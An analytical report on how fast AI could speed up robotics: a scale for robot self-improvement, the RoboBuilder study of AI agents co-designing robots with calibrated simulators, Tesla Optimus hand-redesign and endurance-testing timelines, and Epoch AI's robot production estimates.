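All of these projects use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", mostly in a modest sense. In PyRUA-REAL, it means that agents reuse experience and skills from earlier attempts. In Embodied Turing Machines, it means that agents repeatedly find a failure, change the code and keep the change if it helps. Bai and colleagues say that in their system "the recursion is over the artifact, not over the author", meaning that the robot's programs get better while the language model and the procedure that improves the programs stay the same.

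Zhou and colleagues set a higher standard in *Who Improves the Robot?*, published in October 2026. Their six-level scale distinguishes the programs and models a robot uses to do tasks from the procedure that improves them. It also distinguishes gains on the practised task from gains on other tasks.

| Level | What the system changes by itself | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or nothing without people's help | – |
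| L1 | Its programs or models for doing tasks | The task it practised |
| L2 | Also its procedure for improving them | The task it practised |
| L3 | Its programs or models for doing tasks | Other tasks too |
| L4 | Also its procedure for improving them | Other tasks too |
| L5 | The same as L4 | Other tasks, and an independent evaluator confirms that each new procedure works better than the last |

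Only L5 is physical recursive self-improvement. At this level, a robot uses physical experience to improve both its skills and its way of improving, so that later gains come more easily. Let Φ_k be the improvement procedure after k updates, and J(Φ_k) the test score of the robot that this procedure produces. The requirement is

J(Φ_k) > J(Φ_{k−1}),

when both procedures start with the same robot and the same experience and have the same budget. Suppose an agent changes its procedure so that it always checks for a camera error before rewriting a grasp. To show a recursive gain, a laboratory could give the old and new procedures identical robots and ten days each, then test the results on tasks that neither procedure had seen. A graph of rising success rates isn't enough, because a fixed procedure can produce one too.

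The scale also counts tasks as different only if they need different sequences of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking it from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking it from inside a closed cabinet is a different one because the robot has to open the door first. By this standard, ENPIRE's pin-insertion experiment shows improvement on only one task.

Zhou and colleagues found no work in their survey that meets the definition of physical recursive self-improvement. They also accept experience from a physics simulator, so a lack of physical trials can't fully explain this result. Few projects let a system change its own improvement procedure, and fewer still compare the new procedure with the old one under equal conditions.

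If we apply the scale to the three main projects here, the fridge experiment is at L0, because its main task didn't improve and people kept repairing the procedure. Embodied Turing Machines is plausibly at L3, since its library helped with new tasks while the procedure stayed the same. PyRUA-REAL is similar, except that some of its progress depended on human suggestions, and that progress doesn't count on this scale.

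The definition suits the question of whether robots can take over their own improvement, but it may be too narrow for forecasting how fast they will improve. When a company replaces the language model behind a coding agent with a better one, the improvement procedure gets better, but this doesn't count towards L5 because the change comes from outside. Such a replacement still improved SimEX's results. During an intelligence explosion, these replacements could be frequent, and robots' skills could improve quickly even though no robot had improved its own way of learning.

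The fridge experiment suggests this may not work automatically. Its agents switched to a newer model after round 75, though with a lower setting for reasoning length, and they still could not get the robot to find the top shelf reliably.

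## RoboBuilder: AI agents design robots and people build them

The agents in ENPIRE and the fridge experiment could change a robot's software but not its body. In November 2026, a team at MIT tested whether agents can design the hardware too. In *RoboBuilder*, agents designed a robot's body and its control program together, which is called co-design. The researchers then built the designs that had crossed an obstacle in simulation and tested them on a real copy of it. The results are evidence about how many prototypes a good AI designer would need, which is the main point on which forecasts of fast robotics progress differ.

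### Robots that evolved in a simulator

Computers designed robots long before language models could. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) started with 200 empty designs. A program made random changes, such as adding a bar, attaching a motor or rewiring the small neural network that controlled the motors. It simulated each new robot on a flat floor, and the designs that crawled farther were more likely to be copied and changed again. After 300 to 600 generations and about 100,000 simulations, Lipson and Pollack printed three of the best designs in plastic.

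The simulator poorly predicted which of the three robots would crawl farthest. One crawled 85.1 centimetres in simulation but only 23.4 on a real floor, and another crawled 59.6 in simulation but only 22.5 on the floor (both adjusted for the printed robots' smaller size). Their limbs slipped because the simulated friction was unrealistic. The third robot had the lowest simulated score, 38.5, and the highest real one, 38.4. Three robots are a very small sample, but a large search tends to pick designs that score well because of the simulator's errors.

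Each robot took 12 to 22 hours to print but needed little human work to assemble. The printer made each joint with the ball already inside its socket, so a person only had to snap in the motors.

### Ten obstacles and one box of parts

The MIT researchers gave their agents a box of about 3,000 toy-like pieces that snap together. The pieces came in 132 types, including bricks, beams, axles, gears, wheels, chains, motors and battery boxes. For each task, an agent had to design a robot that could cross one of ten obstacles: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a lower landing, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw, or a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each obstacle came at three levels of difficulty, with tighter time limits at the higher levels.

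The agent also wrote an open-loop program, a timed list of motor commands that the robot follows without sensing anything. If a wheel slips, the program continues without correcting for it.

Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible robots. The researchers estimate the number of ways to assemble N pieces as

(T × S × O)^N / N!

where T is the 132 types of part, S is about 10 free places to attach the next piece, and O is 4 orientations. Dividing by N! removes duplicates that differ only in the order of assembly. With 25 pieces this gives about 10^68 robots, and the median robot that passed had 114 pieces. The estimate is crude (it ignores collisions, for example), but a designer clearly needs a good idea of where to look.

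An agent had 30 simulations per task. If none succeeded, it got 30 more and could design one type of 3D-printed part, in up to four copies. Software rejected designs with overlapping parts or gears that would not mesh. To pass, a robot had to reach the goal and stay upright for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start one millimetre to the side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds.

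The researchers tested four agents: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. For comparison, they ran a random search and a genetic algorithm, and asked each language model for a design in a single answer, without any simulation. The genetic algorithm is an evolutionary method, but unlike Lipson and Pollack's, it combines parts of existing designs to make new ones.

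The agents passed 86 of their 120 tasks in simulation, while the two searches passed none with the same budget of 30 simulations per task. That small budget put the searches at a disadvantage, since Lipson and Pollack's program used about 100,000 simulations. With 300 simulations each, the searches passed 3 of 20 attempts at level 1. The best single answers solved only 2 of 30 tasks, so the agents needed feedback as well as engineering knowledge.

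### Measuring pins and tilting boards

These results would have meant little with the first simulator, whose physical values the researchers had set from public data about the parts and from estimates. In an initial round, they built 15 agent designs that had passed in that simulator and ran them 44 times, but none crossed the real course. Tyres gripped less than expected, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted away from each other.

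The sim-to-real gap in this experiment has an exact definition. Let V be 1 if a design passes in simulation, and Y be 1 if it crosses the real obstacle. The gap is

Δ = Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1],

the probability that a design fails in reality after passing in simulation. For those 15 designs it was 100%.

An agent running Opus 5.5 then worked on improving the simulator. It first asked for bench tests (simple measurements of single parts or small assemblies), which people carried out. The most striking result concerned the friction pin, a peg that joins two beams and holds them at an angle by friction alone. In the simulator, a pin could resist a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres, enough to support about 25 grams at the end of a 10-centimetre arm. A real pin resisted only 4.5 newton-millimetres, enough for less than 5 grams, so some arms that stayed up in simulation would have dropped in reality.

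For friction, someone put a brick on one of the course boards and tilted the board until the brick slid. At that angle θ, the part of the brick's weight that pulls it down the slope, mg sin θ, equals the greatest possible friction, μmg cos θ, so

μ = tan θ.

The brick slid at 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.42. A small test car slid at 23 degrees in one orientation and at 15 in another, so a single coefficient would have described it badly.

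To measure how firmly bricks hold together, someone hung weights from a motor attached by four studs, the small bumps on top of a brick. The joint gave way at 515 grams, or about 1.26 newtons per stud. All these tests are easy and need almost no equipment. Knowing which ones to ask for was hard, and the agent worked that out from the failures.

Next the agent compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same robots, and added effects that the simulator had left out. In one video a motor whined while the wheels stood still, so the agent made loosely mounted gears slip in the simulator. In another the battery box fell off on a steep ramp, so it made stud joints separate under too much load. This is system identification, but it is harder here than for OpenAI's robot hand, because the simulator's values must also hold for robots that nobody has designed yet. It therefore makes sense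 to measure individual parts, which later designs will reuse.

The agent kept a change to the simulator only if it reproduced the outcomes of one set of videos and also held for a second, validation set. The finished simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of the 10 in the validation set. These figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly, because the agent had used the validation videos to choose which changes to keep.

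The 86 new designs are a better test. The researchers built all of them, and 57 (66%) crossed the real course. The true rate is probably between 56% and 75%. The designs before and after the calibration were different, but the rise from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is far too large to be due to chance. The calibration required 26 small robots and about 27 hours of building and filming, which seems a very good use of time.

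### How the designs did on real courses

The agents' results got worse with difficulty both in simulation and on the real courses.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in simulation, out of 40 | 39 (98%) | 28 (70%) | 19 (48%) |
| Robots that then crossed the real course | 30 (77%) | 19 (68%) | 8 (42%) |
| Share of all 40 tasks solved in reality | 75% | 48% | 20% |

Each robot had up to three tries and needed only one success, but retries helped less than they might have. At levels 1 and 2, 127 of 188 tries (68%) succeeded. If the failures had been random, 97% of robots with three tries would have crossed at least once, but only 73% of the robots did. Most failures must have had a lasting cause in the design, the simulator or the way somebody built the robot.

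A better simulator would not catch all of these causes. Some robots were slightly asymmetric, and others had gears that the builder fitted too tightly. The researchers built each design only once, so nobody can tell how often a second copy would have behaved differently.

They also didn't build designs that failed in simulation, although some might have worked. In a separate test, two robots each crossed one more obstacle in reality than the simulator had predicted, so a good design can fail in simulation.

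### Redesigning from a video of the failure

At levels 1 and 2, when a robot failed, the agent that had designed it received videos of the failed attempts. The agent had to write down what happened, which part was responsible, and whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the construction. It could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the robot then failed in the corrected simulator too.

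For example, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to climb over round bumps. The robot crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps in the simulation from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated wheels then spun too. It replaced them with whegs, rotating legs that work like a wheel without a rim, and the new robot crossed the bumps.

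After one round of redesign, failures at these levels fell from 18 to 5. The share of simulated passes that worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%.

Other factors may explain some of that gain. New designs also had to pass at least three of five simulations with randomly varied motors and starting positions, and this stricter test could have helped by itself. Nobody rebuilt the failed robots unchanged to see whether more careful assembly would have been enough. The agents had also seen their robots fail on the same course before redesigning them for it. So the 93% measures how well agents recover from a known failure, and their next new designs might do no better than 73%.

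The results still give a rough count of prototypes. At levels 1 and 2, the researchers built 67 original designs and 17 redesigns of the ones that failed, and got 62 working robots. That is about 1.4 robots built for each one that worked, or 1.8 counting the 26 calibration robots. For machines made of familiar parts, a good designer with a calibrated simulator apparently needs very few prototypes. The count leaves out 13 tasks that the agents never solved in simulation, which might have required more physical experiments.

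### Simulated and physical iterations

In total, the agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots, and people built 135 by hand in about 240 hours. That is roughly 122 simulations and 1.8 hours of manual work per physical robot. At that rate, one person would have needed about eleven working years to build all 12,774 designs.

However, 11,689 of the simulations were used to make designs lighter or faster, and the researchers did not build those designs. The search for designs that could cross an obstacle took 3,538 simulations and led to 87 physical robots, so about 41 simulations per robot is a fairer ratio.

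The hours are also an estimate. The researchers timed the assembly of one 125-piece robot and applied its rate of 43 seconds per piece to the others, so the median design of 114 pieces takes about 80 minutes to assemble. They then added half an hour of testing per robot per course. Printing took another 106 hours of machine time.

| Purpose | Robots | Manual work | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the simulator | 26 | 27 hours | – |
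| Crossing one obstacle | 87 | 156 hours | 46 hours |
| Crossing all ten obstacles | 4 | 23 hours | 23 hours |
| Redesigns after failures | 18 | 35 hours | 37 hours |

The agents' sessions on the single-obstacle tasks lasted about 253 hours in total, compared with 156 hours of manual work on the resulting robots. By Amdahl's law, an agent that needed no time at all would make the combined work only 2.6 times as fast. A company could speed up both parts by running all 120 sessions at once and hiring ten technicians, but adding sessions is much easier than adding technicians.

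An AI can also shorten the manual work by designing robots that are easier to build. The median design used 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing design with the fewest pieces for the same task. A robot with 44 pieces instead of 114 would take about half an hour to assemble, so each physical cycle, including half an hour of testing, would last about an hour instead of almost two. The agents had no reason to use fewer pieces, because none of their tasks rewarded easy assembly.

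### Good first ideas mattered more than many ideas

If physical tests are slow, it helps to know whether an AI finds good designs by trying many different machines or by starting with the right one. The researchers grouped similar designs and counted a move to a new group as a new idea. The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which each agent had to design one robot for all ten level-1 obstacles.

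| Agent | Tasks passed in simulation | Ideas tried before passing | Runs that passed with the first idea | Real obstacles its single robot crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 80% | 1.5 | 57% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 1.5 | 53% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 1.9 | 40% | 5 of 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 2.2 | 25% | 2 of 10 |

An agent that passes early has no reason to explore further, which may make exploring look harmful in the table. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that some agents passed and others failed. On those tasks, the number of ideas an agent tried in its first ten simulations did not predict whether it would pass.

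On average, switching to a new kind of machine improved the best result so far three to four times as much as a small adjustment did. But agents rarely switched, even when they were stuck, and those that failed a task typically ran 33 simulations in a row without improvement. When Opus 5.5 tried a new kind of machine, it beat the agent's previous best 43% of the time, compared with about 15% for the other three models.

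The researchers conclude that the best agent's main advantage is the engineering knowledge it starts with. This is plausible, though each agent attempted each task only once. The conclusion also supports the view that a much more capable AI would need fewer prototypes because it would choose better ones. Experience within the benchmark seems to have mattered less. The agents wrote down lessons after each task and could read them at the next level, but they passed almost as many tasks in a small test without these notes.

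This knowledge was not enough for the agents to design a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles. Every agent could pass nine or ten of the level-1 obstacles separately, but its combined robot crossed at most six. The obstacles have conflicting requirements, since bumps call for high ground clearance, the bridge for a narrow body, and the rope for a light robot that can hang from a cord. Splitting the work among ten specialist agents and one that combined their designs let three of the four agents reach seven obstacles in their best runs, though only in simulation. A household robot has many such conflicts, so success at separate tasks may be weak evidence of how soon an AI could design one.

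### When the agent cannot see the final test

RoboBuilder's agents could run the test they had to pass. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Georgia Tech, made the test harder to pass. Its 51 simulated tasks include designing a wheeled base that can carry any of three commercial robot arms while the arm holds a load at twelve points on a shelf. The instructions list the required properties, such as stability, but not how the software will test them.

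Most of the 11 AI systems produced structurally valid bases, but all 11 scored zero on static stability margin, a measure of how far the loaded base is from tipping over. *RLE-Bench* presents this as evidence that agents overlook physical consequences. That fits the weaker systems, six of which also scored zero at the shelf. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 92% of the available credit there, even though tipping over counted as a failure. The best bases therefore worked without the safety margin the benchmark required. The stability score also counts only the worst of the three arms, so a base that was stable with two of them could still score zero.

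In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to design a small gorilla-like robot from a picture, descriptions of its tasks, data on available motors and examples of how to assemble them. Because building every design would cost too much, they wrote 23 automatic checks, such as whether a tool can reach each screw and whether the limbs collide. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15, while none of the three older models' designs passed more than 6. The difference is large, but the evidence is weak because each model produced only one design.

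People then corrected the remaining faults in the Astra design by hand and printed it. The finished gorilla performed movements that an agent had trained in simulation. The latest model did much of the mechanical design, but an engineer still had to correct its work before the robot could be built.

### What the agents did not have to do

All of RoboBuilder's standard parts were available before the work began, so no agent had to find a supplier, wait for a delivery or deal with a part that differed from its description. Any new parts a design needed were printed in plastic. The 19 robots with printed parts needed about 5.6 hours of printing each, roughly three times as long as the manual work on an average robot, although a printer can run overnight.

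The motors were also ready-made, and the agents could choose from only eight controllable ones. They could gear a motor down or add a second one, but they could not design a lighter motor or try a new material. A simulator calibrated on existing parts would be of limited use for that kind of research.

The robots had no sensors, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary robots. This made the task more difficult in one way, because a robot that drifted sideways on the bridge could not correct itself. A simple feedback controller might have prevented some of the real-world failures. But the lack of sensors also spared the agents much of the work in robotics, such as choosing and placing sensors, running cables, and writing a program that responds to sensor readings.

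People did all the assembly, so this step was less automated than in Lipson and Pollack's process, where robots came out of the printer almost complete. The MIT researchers list a robot that builds and tests designs as future work. With the agents' current designs, that robot would have to work around parts already in place, which blocked 20 insertions in the median design.

The robots hardly needed to be durable. Many weighed less than half a kilogram, and the fastest crossed their obstacles in about a second. If something broke during an attempt, people repaired it before the next one. A robot that stripped a gear after its first crossing would have counted as a success, whereas a commercial robot joint has to survive millions of movements.

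## Tesla Optimus: what a hardware redesign costs in time

Tesla is trying to build a robot whose joints do last that long. Optimus is a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, and Tesla wants to make millions of them for factories and later for homes. The company has plenty of money, computing power and manufacturing experience, but after five years of development it still hadn't solved the problems with the robot's hands.

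### Five years of targets

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced Optimus in August 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume. Thirteen months later, a prototype walked on stage. A lighter second generation followed in December 2023, and in late 2024 Tesla showed a new hand with its motors moved into the forearm. Prototypes arrived roughly when Musk said they would, but production and sales did not.

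| When Musk said it | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| April 2024 | Perhaps sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | None |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots built in 2025 | Tesla fell short |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Between April 2024 and October 2026, the expected date of the first outside sales of Optimus moved back by two years, partly because of the robot's hands. In October 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Tesla had a stock of robot bodies without hands and forearms.

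In 2026 Tesla stopped making two of its older cars at its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus. It cleared the old line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and in September it approved three suppliers for mass production. On 21 October it announced that production had begun. It did not publish how many robots it had built, and 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, points out that the quarterly report left Optimus's production capacity blank.

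Tesla has most of the equipment in place to build a million robots a year, but that figure is a design target. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate, which is about 20,000 robots a week. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, he again named the last quarter of 2027 as the target for production at scale (财联社, *特斯拉股东会实录*, 2026).

Tesla claimed in its letter to shareholders that the current manufacturing process is already good enough for a commercial product. Even if it is, the product isn't finished. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk told analysts the same day that Tesla still had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use.

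Some of the delay is in software, as Musk also said that the robot's AI needed a lot of work. Millions of Tesla cars send back driving data, but no such fleet of robots exists, so the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". A much better AI might need far less practice, but the robot would still need a hand durable enough for the work.

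### How a new finger gear changes the rest of the robot

When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer named the hand and its custom gears, whose reliability was still in doubt. Musk added that fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also withstand constant wear, and that a robot's skin doesn't heal.

Suppose a finger's gearbox wears out too early. (This example is invented, since Tesla has not published the details of its redesigns.) The engineers make the gear teeth wider so that they last longer. The gearbox now takes up more of the forearm, so they choose a smaller motor with half the torque. To keep the finger as strong as before, they double the gear ratio N, because

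finger torque = N × efficiency × motor torque.

But the motor's rotor, the part that spins, resists changes in the finger's speed in proportion to N². Doubling N with the same rotor would quadruple this resistance. A smaller motor has a lighter rotor, which offsets some of the increase, but the finger may still hit a glass harder than it used to. If it does, the programmers have to slow it down before contact.

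The arm also has to carry the extra metal. If the new hand is 200 grams heavier and the robot holds it 60 centimetres from the shoulder, the shoulder needs another 1.2 newton-metres of torque, which is 10% more if it needed 12 before. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the torque, so the shoulder motor produces about 21% more heat whenever the robot holds its arm out. A motor that was already close to its limit will need better cooling or thicker wires, which add more weight.

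A new hand also makes some of the old software and data less useful, as OpenAI apparently found when an older policy did much worse on its modified robot hand. If Tesla changes the fingers after thousands of robots have trained with the old ones, it may have to collect some of the training data again.

A supplier has to make samples of the new gear, and Tesla has to measure them. If the housing has changed shape, it needs a new mould and new fixtures to hold it during hand assembly. Magnets can also cause delays. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists China's limits on rare-earth magnet exports among the project's unsolved problems. Tesla could design a motor without these magnets, but it would then have to repeat the whole sequence.

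Many changes are much smaller. Good engineers fix the size, weight and connections of each module early so that changing one module doesn't force changes to the others. A harder coating on the same gear affects almost nothing else, but even that needs an endurance test.

### From one prototype to 20,000 a week

A new machine normally goes through three stages. Engineers first build a few prototypes by hand and adjust each one until it works. They then set up a pilot line, where production workers build perhaps a few hundred machines with nearly final tools, so that the engineers can find out which parts don't fit and which steps people get wrong. The third stage is volume production, where every part has to fit without adjustment, so the company pays for moulds, cutters and fixtures made specially for the product, which are together called tooling.

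Tesla appears to have overlapped the last two stages, since it installed most of its high-volume production line while the hand's design was still changing. This saves months of waiting for equipment if the changes are small. If they are large, Tesla will have to rebuild some of the tools.

Twenty thousand robots a week is one every 30 seconds, day and night. If, for example, each hand contained 20 gears and a machine took five minutes to cut one, Tesla would need 800,000 gears a week and about 400 machines. That helps explain why it is designing its own production equipment. At the December meeting, Musk said that some new gear-making methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones and accurate to within micrometres. In the example, a tenfold gain would reduce the 400 machines to 40, but Tesla would then have to develop and debug the gear-cutting machines as well as the gears.

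Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the slowest of them to set the pace. If c_i is the number of part i that arrives each week and n_i is the number in each robot, weekly output can't exceed

the smallest value of c_i / n_i.

If Tesla has motors for 20,000 robots but finger gears for only 500, it can finish 500. Faulty parts also limit output. If one part in 100,000 is faulty, about one robot in ten will contain a faulty part.

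No public figure exists for the cost of redesigning the hand. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development, up 69% from a year earlier, and $4.73 billion on capital investment, which had more than doubled. Those sums also cover cars, computing and other projects.

### Why some faults take months to appear

A robot that works around the clock reaches 720 hours in a month and 3,000 hours in a little over four months. Some faults can show up on any day, such as a badly soldered wire coming loose. Others come from wear and hardly ever appear early. Engineers often describe both with the Weibull distribution, which gives the fraction of parts that have failed by time t:

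F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / η)^β).

The parameter η is the time by which 63% of parts have failed. If β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If β is larger than 1, the risk rises with age.

Suppose η is 3,000 hours, and Tesla runs 100 hands for 150 hours each, a little over six days. If β is 1, the test should produce about five failures, enough for engineers to study. If β is 4, a plausible value for wear, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.06%. Running 10,000 hands for the same time would raise that chance only to about 6%. The engineers would conclude that the hand was fine, and most of the hands would then fail in customers' factories within a few months.

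So parallel testing, which works well for comparing policies, helps much less here. The test needs fairly few hands if it runs for long enough. If 29 hands all survive 3,000 hours, Tesla can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such hands would, but it has to wait 125 days for the result.

The robots in the Optimus Academy would also reveal some faults much sooner than others. If 10,000 of them practised for 20 hours a day, they would log 200,000 hours daily, and rare accidental faults would show up almost immediately. A gear that wears out at 3,000 hours would still take about five months to fail, because each robot would run for only 20 hours a day.

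Engineers shorten such waits with accelerated tests. They can leave out idle time. For example, a finger that closes every ten seconds at work can close every two seconds in the laboratory. They can also increase the load. A ball bearing's life is roughly proportional to 1 / load³, so doubling the load makes it wear out eight times as fast, and 3,000 hours of wear takes 375 hours, or about 16 days.

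Too much load can cause a different fault, such as overheated grease or a gear tooth that snaps before it has had time to wear. To check that the fast test is valid, engineers have to compare the gears it breaks with gears that failed in normal use, and for a new material there may be none yet.

### What Unitree does faster

Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, China, releases humanoids at a very different pace from Tesla. It introduced the H1 in August 2023 for about $90,000, the smaller G1 in May 2024 from $16,000, and the R1, about 1.2 metres tall, in July 2025 from $5,900. Musk has talked of a price of around $20,000 for Optimus, but Tesla has not set one. On the morning of Tesla's December meeting, the investor article *Tesla Aktie* noted that Unitree and other Chinese companies already reported revenue from humanoids, while Tesla gave no figures for robots built or delivered.

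Unitree's record shows that a company can design a new walking humanoid and start selling it within about a year. Much of the five years Tesla has gone without a sale comes from its decision to wait for a robot that can do factory work, and not only from the physics of motors and gears.

The comparison with Unitree is less useful for judging hands, because Unitree's cheapest models come without dexterous ones, and many of its customers are laboratories and universities, which can let a robot rest between experiments or send it back for repair. Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics, two other rivals, are at least as far along as Tesla, but they are also struggling with hands, durability and AI. If several well-funded companies are stuck on the same problems, bad management at Tesla probably isn't the main cause.

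Unitree also benefits from being close to many suppliers, and it develops its own motors and gearboxes. If a sample part takes one day to arrive by van instead of seven by air and through customs, ten rounds of samples take 60 fewer days. The three suppliers that Tesla approved in September, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, come from the same Chinese province as Unitree, but Tesla works with them from across the Pacific. Moving the engineers next to the suppliers would remove most of the shipping delay without any advance in AI, but testing how long a gear lasts would take just as long.

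### What a capable AI could shorten

The following table compares a hypothetical redesign of a finger gearbox with and without a very capable AI. All the durations are illustrative guesses, and none comes from Tesla. Both columns include the 16-day accelerated test because human engineers already use such tests.

| Step | People | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 28 days | 2 days |
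| Finding a supplier and agreeing a contract | 28 days | 7 days |
| Making tools and the first parts | 56 days | 35 days |
| Assembly and new control software | 14 days | 4 days |
| Accelerated endurance test | 16 days | 16 days |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 14 days | 1 day |
| Total | 156 days | 65 days |

The AI makes the cycle 2.4 times as fast. It helps most with design and fault analysis. It could read the motor currents of every robot in the fleet and notice that one batch of gears was getting stiffer, which might take a team of people weeks. It could also ask 200 suppliers for a price in one morning, though someone at each supplier still has to check whether the company can make the part. Toolmaking speeds up less because a mould still has to be cut, hardened and tested.

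If no accelerated test is valid for the new gear and it has to run for the full 3,000 hours, the totals are 265 and 174 days, so the AI is only about 1.5 times as fast.

An AI may be able to avoid some of that wait by measuring wear before anything breaks. If a gear tooth loses 2 micrometres in the first 300 hours and can lose 20 before it fails, it should last about 3,000 hours if it keeps wearing at the same rate. Getting this estimate takes less than two weeks of continuous running. The method doesn't work for a crack that starts inside the metal and grows unseen, unless a sensor can detect the crack early.

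The largest saving could come from testing many designs at once. Suppose each new gearbox has a 30% chance of passing. A team that tries one at a time will need 3.3 cycles on average, or about 520 days. If an AI designs ten different gearboxes and has them made and tested together, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass after a single cycle of 65 days, which is eight times as fast. Tesla could afford ten sets of tools for a part this small. But the calculation assumes that the designs fail independently. If all ten use a grease that breaks down after 2,000 hours, they will all fail, and the AI will have to start another cycle.

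## Epoch AI's production study: how fast robot factories could be built

Once a gearbox passes its endurance test, a company that wants to sell millions of robots still needs factories, workers and a steady supply of every other part. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an estimate of how quickly the world could put all this in place. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most of the manual work that people do, so demand is almost unlimited and robot makers have no trouble raising money. They estimate that three years later the world could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

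Robots have not made this leap yet. In a separate report on robot capabilities, Epoch AI found that most demonstrations show robots doing specific tasks in specific settings they were trained for. Few show robots handling new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining.

### Robot output in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five types were made worldwide in 2025, and how fast output had been growing since 2022. The last column shows the factor by which output grows each year, 2^(12/D), where D is the doubling time in months.

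| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 times |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 times |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 times |

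If humanoid output kept doubling at this rate, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They also note that most buyers in 2025 wanted a humanoid for research or marketing, so little can be learned from those purchases about the market for robots that do useful work. The trend is still some evidence of how fast output could grow, because makers achieved it without much investment in automated production lines.

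Quadrupeds are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

Denain and Rivière's 2031 projections for drones and wheeled robots do not match the growth rates in the table. They extrapolate to 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots, but six years of growth at those rates gives only about 73 million and 108 million. Their 2030 estimates, which include a demand shock, do roughly match the table.

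Production of robotic arms will probably keep growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of more than 600,000 industrial robots for 2025 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At that pace, output would double about every nine years.

### Humanoid sales in 2026

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies ship. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports a total of about 13,000, while CGTN (2026) cites a count of about 18,000 by the research firm IDC. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese makers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

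Part of the problem is deciding which robots count as humanoids. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells some models on wheels. Its rival Unitree objects to calling these humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics doesn't require legs, but it leaves out consumer and military robots. It counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

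Growth is safer to measure within one firm's figures. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 humanoid robots for 2025, the same number as Epoch AI. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026 and a forecast of more than 50,000 for the whole year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives more than 16,000 for the third quarter.

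A rise from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year means sales doubled about every 7.3 months. The rise during 2026, from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter, implies a doubling time of about 8.3 months. So growth has slowed a little, as Denain and Rivière expected. They assume a doubling time of about nine months by the end of 2027, with output at roughly 200,000 humanoids a year. If the third-quarter rate of 64,000 a year doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 by then, so their assumption still looks reasonable.

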